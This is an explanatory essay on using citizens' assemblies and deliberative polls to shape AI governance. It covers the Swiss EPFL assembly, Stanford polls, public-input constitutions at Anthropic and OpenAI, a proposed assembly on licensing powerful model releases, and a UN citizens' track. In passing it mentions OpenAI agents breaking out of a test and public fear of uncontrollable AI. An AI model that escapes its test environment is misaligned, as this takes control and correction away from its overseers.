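EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how the organisers filled the seats:

1. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, balanced by age and sex.
2. Each person received a letter with an invitation to answer a questionnaire about AI, and 734 did.
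3. Of those, 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days.
4. The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political views, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to meet them as closely as possible.
5. They drew 40 people at random on those terms and replaced anyone who dropped out in the same way.

The lottery prevents organisers from inviting people they expect to agree with them, and campaigners from filling the room with supporters. The adjustment in the fourth step corrects for some of the differences between people who volunteer and people who don't. University graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but only 37.5% of the final group. About 17% of the graduates who volunteered got a seat, compared with about 28% of the other volunteers.

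Adjusting the odds can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. Only about one in 40 of the people who received a letter volunteered, and they may have been unusually interested in AI or in attending meetings. People on the political right made up 7% of the volunteers but 11% of everyone who answered the questionnaire, and the final draw only partly corrected the difference. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, concludes from three American cases that people are ready and willing to take part in well-designed deliberation. The Swiss figures suggest that only a minority are, at least when the deliberation takes two weekends.

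### Balanced briefings and control groups

Organisers usually first draft a briefing that sets out the facts and the main arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers with different views then check the draft for errors and omissions. At the event, participants discuss the material in small groups, agree on questions and put them to experts who disagree with one another. In a deliberative poll, participants also fill in confidential questionnaires before and after the event, as NORC's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* describes, so they can change their minds privately.

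A control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the event. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes a 2023 poll about the future of California that had two control groups, one of which received the video briefing. Suppose researchers used this design to study support for licensing AI companies, and support started at 50% in every group:

| Group | Support afterwards | Change |
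|---|---|---|
| No briefing, no discussion | 54% | +4 |
| Video briefing only | 61% | +11 |
| Briefing and discussion | 65% | +15 |

The first group's four points must come from something else, such as a frightening news story that week. The briefing accounts for about seven more points and the discussion for the remaining four. Without control groups, the organisers would have credited the whole 15 points to deliberation.

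Even a well-measured average can hide changes in people's opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deliberation that moves everyone in the same direction from deliberation that changes who agrees with whom. If 20 supporters of licensing became opponents and 20 opponents became supporters, the average would stay the same although 40 people had changed their minds.

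Members of the Swiss assembly reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, and the change was statistically significant. But the assembly had no control group, so nobody can say whether the lectures, the discussions or four pleasant days at a technical university caused the change. The organisers could have created a comparison group cheaply by sending the same questionnaires to the 137 volunteers who weren't selected.

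### What organisers have asked the public so far

In October 2025, Stanford University asked members of the public to discuss the proposals in Colorado's AI law. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use AI systems.

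Comparing only the final answers would give a margin of error of about nine points for the difference between deliberators and controls in the national groups, and 18 points in the Colorado groups. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the estimate more precise. Still, the 52 Coloradans' answers could show their legislators a large majority much more reliably than a narrow one.

The poll dealt with software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a flat. It did not cover generative AI, so it has little bearing on models that might escape human control. The poll's influence on the law is also hard to establish. Government Technology reports that legislators postponed enforcement from February to June 2026, but they had voted for the delay before the poll took place.

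The Swiss assembly had a much broader subject. On the first weekend, its 40 members heard from experts and two members of parliament, and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second weekend, they chose five issues, drafted proposals and voted on the final wording. The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical practice.

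None of the 20 deals specifically with losing control of powerful AI, although 63% of the 734 residents surveyed were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Slightly fewer, 59%, were that concerned about job losses. Yet jobs became one of the assembly's five issues, while the only text on control is a general request in the preamble to limit AI's autonomous decisions. The members may have thought jobs a better subject for Swiss law. The briefing may also have influenced them, because the opening lecture covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects.

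The University of Edinburgh held a one-day event in spring 2026 for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The university calls it a "stakeholder assembly", though its headline, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, might lead a reader to think it was a citizens' assembly. The event's participants recommended that Britain set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. They also called for a legal test of public benefit before companies could use Scottish health data, and for trusts that would give communities a share of the gains from new data centres. These are useful suggestions from people who know the institutions, but they don't show what the Scottish public thinks.

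A forum in November 2025 discussed AI agents, a topic closer to advanced AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online, in a project with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but they became more open to these if a user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. These findings are helpful to a company designing a payments agent, but they offer little guidance on what should happen when an agent breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's models did eight months after the forum.

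The People's Panel on AI came closest to this subject in 2023, when its members followed Britain's AI Safety Summit, which dealt mainly with catastrophic risks. Davies (2026) says in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that over four days they watched webcasts, questioned experts who had been at the summit and wrote recommendations. Davies works for Connected by Data, the campaign group behind the panel, and thinks the panel's recommendations added depth to the summit's discussions. The panel shows that people with no background in AI can follow a debate about advanced AI and respond within a week.

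The European Union has also included AI in an official citizens' panel. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy. AI was one of many topics, along with media literacy, social cohesion and preparing for crises. The Commission made only a weak commitment, saying that the proposals would inform its work.

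### Public input to the companies' own rules

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help write a "constitution", the list of principles used to train a model. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's suggestions on an online platform called Polis, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

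Polis groups people who vote alike, and the organisers kept only statements that had enough support in both groups. Suppose one group has 700 members, 80% of whom like a rule, and the other has 300 members, 20% of whom like it. The rule has 62% support overall, but it fails because most of the second group rejects it. This method protects a minority from the majority, but it also tends to favour bland principles and leave out the disputes that a government most needs to settle. In the actual exercise, the organisers excluded one group's preference for the common good and the other's preference for individual liberty.

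About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Anthropic trained one small model on each text and found that the two models were equally good at language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in one test, a difference that Anthropic called clear but small.

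The organisers made many choices and disclosed them. They admitted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because others had submitted irrelevant statements in a pilot. They removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275, and then merged similar ones. Each step was defensible, but together they gave the organisers a good deal of influence over the result.

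In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Abiri (2026) criticizes Anthropic's much longer constitution of January 2026 for never referring to this experiment. Abiri argues that publishing a document makes a company transparent but doesn't give it democratic authority, and that a 50% overlap also means 50% divergence. The second point overstates the divergence, because a principle missing from the company's list isn't necessarily one the company opposes. But the main criticism stands, because the company asked for the public's views and was then free to drop them without giving a reason.

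OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with its Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), and made changes where the two differed. This links public input to a decision more clearly than most governments have done, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

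Both companies asked how a model should behave once people are using it. They did not ask whether to build the model, how fast to go or what the company should prove before releasing it. Meta also limited an earlier deliberative poll to chatbots and how they should interact with people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that the poll involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

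The Collective Intelligence Project has since run regular online discussions of broader questions, such as whether people trust AI and how it is changing their lives. The number of participants is somewhat uncertain, since its *How the World Lives with AI* reports more than 6,000 people in seven rounds, while its *Democracy and AI* reports over 10,000 in six dialogues in 2025. Both say the project reached about 70 countries or more. Because the rounds take place every other month, they can detect changes in opinion that a single assembly would miss.

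### Which decisions suit the public

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides the work of governing AI into four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. An emergency response also has to be fast, but an assembly can decide in advance what officials may and may not do.

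Most decisions about advanced AI involve both values and technical judgement. Suppose a regulator requires companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and any model that scores above a cut-off has to wait for further checks. With a lenient cut-off, the test catches 80% of dangerous models and delays 10% of safe ones. With a strict cut-off, it catches 90% but delays 30%. Experts have to estimate these rates, and a public vote can't make the estimates more accurate.

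Experts may also disagree about how many models are dangerous. The table shows what happens to 100 models if 10 are dangerous and if only one is.

| | 10 dangerous models | 1 dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, on average: lenient / strict | 8 / 9 | 0.8 / 0.9 |
| Safe models delayed: lenient / strict | 9 / 27 | 9.9 / 29.7 |
| Extra safe models delayed for each extra dangerous one caught | 18 | 198 |

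No expert can say from technical knowledge alone whether it is worth delaying 18 safe models to stop one dangerous one. That depends on how bad the danger is, what people lose by waiting for a useful model, and how they weigh a small chance of disaster against a near-certain delay. An engineer's opinion on this deserves no more weight than a nurse's. The same is true of how fast development should go and whether companies, their customers or taxpayers should pay for the checking.

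Technical work also involves value judgements that are easy to miss. For example, someone has to decide whether to test if an AI system will help with biological weapons, manipulate lonely teenagers, or both. If a regulator leaves this choice to the testers, they decide which harms matter. A citizens' assembly could choose which harms to test for without having to design the tests.

### An assembly on releasing a powerful model

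A government that plans to license the release of the most capable models could ask an assembly of 100 members what a developer must show before release, and who should decide if the evidence is unclear. At the Swiss rates, 20,000 letters would bring about 500 volunteers, or five for each seat. The organisers would draw 100 of them and ask the other 400 to serve as a control group. The assembly would then meet for six days, two more than in Switzerland.

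1. **Months 1–3:** Developers, safety researchers, sceptics about extinction risk and campaigners on present harms review the briefing. Where they can't agree on a fact, the briefing gives each position and its evidence.
2. **First weekend:** Members learn how companies train and test models. They examine real cases, including the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's revised account of its own incidents, and question experts who draw different conclusions from them.
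3. **Second weekend, two weeks later:** Members work through trade-offs like the one in the table. They also hear from people who would lose by a delay, such as patients waiting for a treatment or owners of small businesses.
4. **Third weekend, two weeks after that:** Members draft recommendations, vote on each one and record the minority's reasons.
5. **Within 90 days:** The government accepts each recommendation or publishes its reasons for refusing. It makes this promise before the first letter goes out.

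The assembly might recommend that testers independent of the developer run the tests, and that the strict cut-off apply to help with mass killing and the lenient one to help with ordinary fraud. It might also want the developer to pay for the tests and to delay the release if the testers disagree. The regulator's scientists would then choose the tests, estimate their error rates and report it if no existing test was good enough to support the rule.

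Members could also make conditional recommendations, such as a strict cut-off if the regulator thinks at least one model in 20 is dangerous and a lenient one otherwise. That way, 100 laypeople wouldn't have to decide which experts are right, and the rule would still be usable if the estimate changed the following year. Some of the members could meet again for a weekend that year to review how officials had applied it.

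### Who decides what is balanced

Experts disagree so deeply about extinction risk that some would object to any briefing on it. Even if both sides got equal time, a sceptic could say that this makes a speculative idea look respectable, and Nate Soares could say that it makes an emergency look like a matter of opinion. The organisers can at least use surveys to show how researchers' estimates vary, and let each side present its best case.

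People who disagree about a policy can sometimes agree on how to describe it. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which supports regulation, wrote a poll on California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, with an economist who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters supported the bill with this wording. Writing the poll jointly gave opponents much less reason to blame the questions, though they could still dispute what the result meant.

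A briefing needs competing experts for contested forecasts, such as those about extinction, but not for factual errors. If one adviser says each chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water, the organisers should correct the figure instead of finding someone to argue the other side.

### Whether organisers can steer the result

Organisers can influence an assembly even if they are honest. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the centre that organised the Swiss assembly, gave the opening lecture and spoke again the next day. The members ended up more favourable to AI and proposed long-term research funding, naming EPFL among the examples. Participants at the Edinburgh event also called for long-term funding of Britain's national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts. Both groups may have been right, and 57% of the Swiss survey's respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly.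 But an organiser shouldn't be the main source of advice on a question that affects its budget.

The Swiss members saw little wrong with the process and rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That is good evidence that nobody bullied them, but weaker evidence of balance, because people can't easily notice missing arguments. At Harvard in March 2026, an audience that heard Soares debate a physicist left more worried about extinction. The two groups differed in many ways, but their responses together suggest that the choice of speakers could matter a great deal.

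Different bodies should therefore fund the assembly, run it and write the briefing. The forum on AI agents partly followed this rule, since academics and non-profits from outside the companies vetted its materials. Running two assemblies with briefings by different teams would be a more demanding check. If both recommended independent testing before release, the government could be fairly confident that the organisers hadn't produced the result.

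### Whether assemblies are too slow

The Swiss assembly met in November 2025 and its report came out in February 2026. AI companies can release several models in that time, so an assembly's judgment of a particular model would often be out of date by the time it was published. The members should set standards that apply to any model, such as who must test it and how much risk is acceptable, because people's views on these change more slowly than the technology.

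Organisers can also work faster. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues describe a process they ran in which people answered questions online, software looked for points that different groups agreed on, and GPT-4 turned those points into draft rules. Experts and members of the public then revised the drafts. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000, and 75–81% of the public supported the resulting policies.

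Participants in a two-week online process spend far less time with the evidence than assembly members do. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* notes that the research showing that discussion can reduce polarisation comes from face-to-face meetings. Fast online methods therefore seem better suited to checking whether an assembly's standards still have support than to setting them. In an emergency, even two weeks may be too long, and officials would have to act within limits agreed beforehand.

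### Whether governments will listen

No government had promised to act on the Swiss proposals, which the organisers offer as "a working basis" for further debate. A government can also use an assembly to look democratic while it delays a decision. Members who gave up several weekends to take part may then trust the government less.

Some officials have listened to the public, usually when they commissioned the consultation themselves and were about to make a decision. Davies describes a 2025 project for Britain's Department for Education, in which teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions about generative AI. Over six weeks, more than 1,000 pupils gave their views, and many stressed how much their relationships with teachers mattered. The department then changed its standards for AI in schools. It had a document to revise and knew what it wanted to ask the pupils, although they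 were not a random sample.

Governments have good reason not to promise to obey an assembly, since voters can't remove its members. Requiring governments to reply in public to its recommendations is a reasonable compromise. It leaves the decision with elected politicians and makes it harder for them to ignore a recommendation without anyone noticing.

### The citizens' track at the United Nations

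Some campaigners want to connect public deliberation to international talks on AI. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that the Dialogue gave every country a seat at the table. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, took little or no part.

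Connected by Data and several partners used the occasion to launch a proposal for a "citizens' track". In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the organizers of such meetings to create "docking points", where they would have to hear and consider evidence from public deliberations. These could include a slot on the main agenda or a chance to comment on the agenda in advance. The campaigners also want the UN to record how public input affected the discussions and report back to the people who gave it.

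Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes three kinds of event that could feed into the talks: short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. These events could draw on plenty of earlier work. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) announces a collection of more than 80 public processes on AI from the past five years, which involved over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries.

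The campaigners presented the plan at an official side event and held a workshop on the next steps after the Dialogue closed. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs found in the governments' discussions, but a citizens' track is not among them. The list does include "multistakeholder engagement", but a government could satisfy that by inviting companies and campaign groups without hearing from anyone chosen by lot.

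Public engagement fell short at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complained that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly, and that women and Indigenous peoples had too little say. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) credit the organisers with consulting widely beforehand, and note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they found it unclear what would happen to those suggestions, and the Dialogue has no power to make any of them binding.

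The campaigners hope that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. At the end of July, Connected by Data (2026) reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget. By September, the organisers were planning to write a toolkit for the assemblies in October, according to CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

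Hundreds of local meetings could bring up problems that diplomats haven't heard of, particularly from people who rarely go online, but they couldn't show how common any view is, because people would choose whether to attend. The Global Citizens' Assembly avoided this problem for climate policy by selecting 100 people by lot, who spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. But the UN has 193 member states, so a group of 100 leaves at least 93 of them unrepresented. A coalition of UN agencies, governments and others is planning deliberative polls in more than 100 countries, which would represent national opinion much better.

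National governments, unlike the UN, can license a model or stop its release. An assembly would therefore probably have more influence over advanced AI if one of the few countries that host leading AI companies promised to reply to it than if it had a slot on the UN's agenda. The citizens' track could still help by giving assemblies in different countries the same questions and briefing materials. Negotiators would then know whether people in, say, India, Brazil and Germany roughly agree on how much risk is acceptable.
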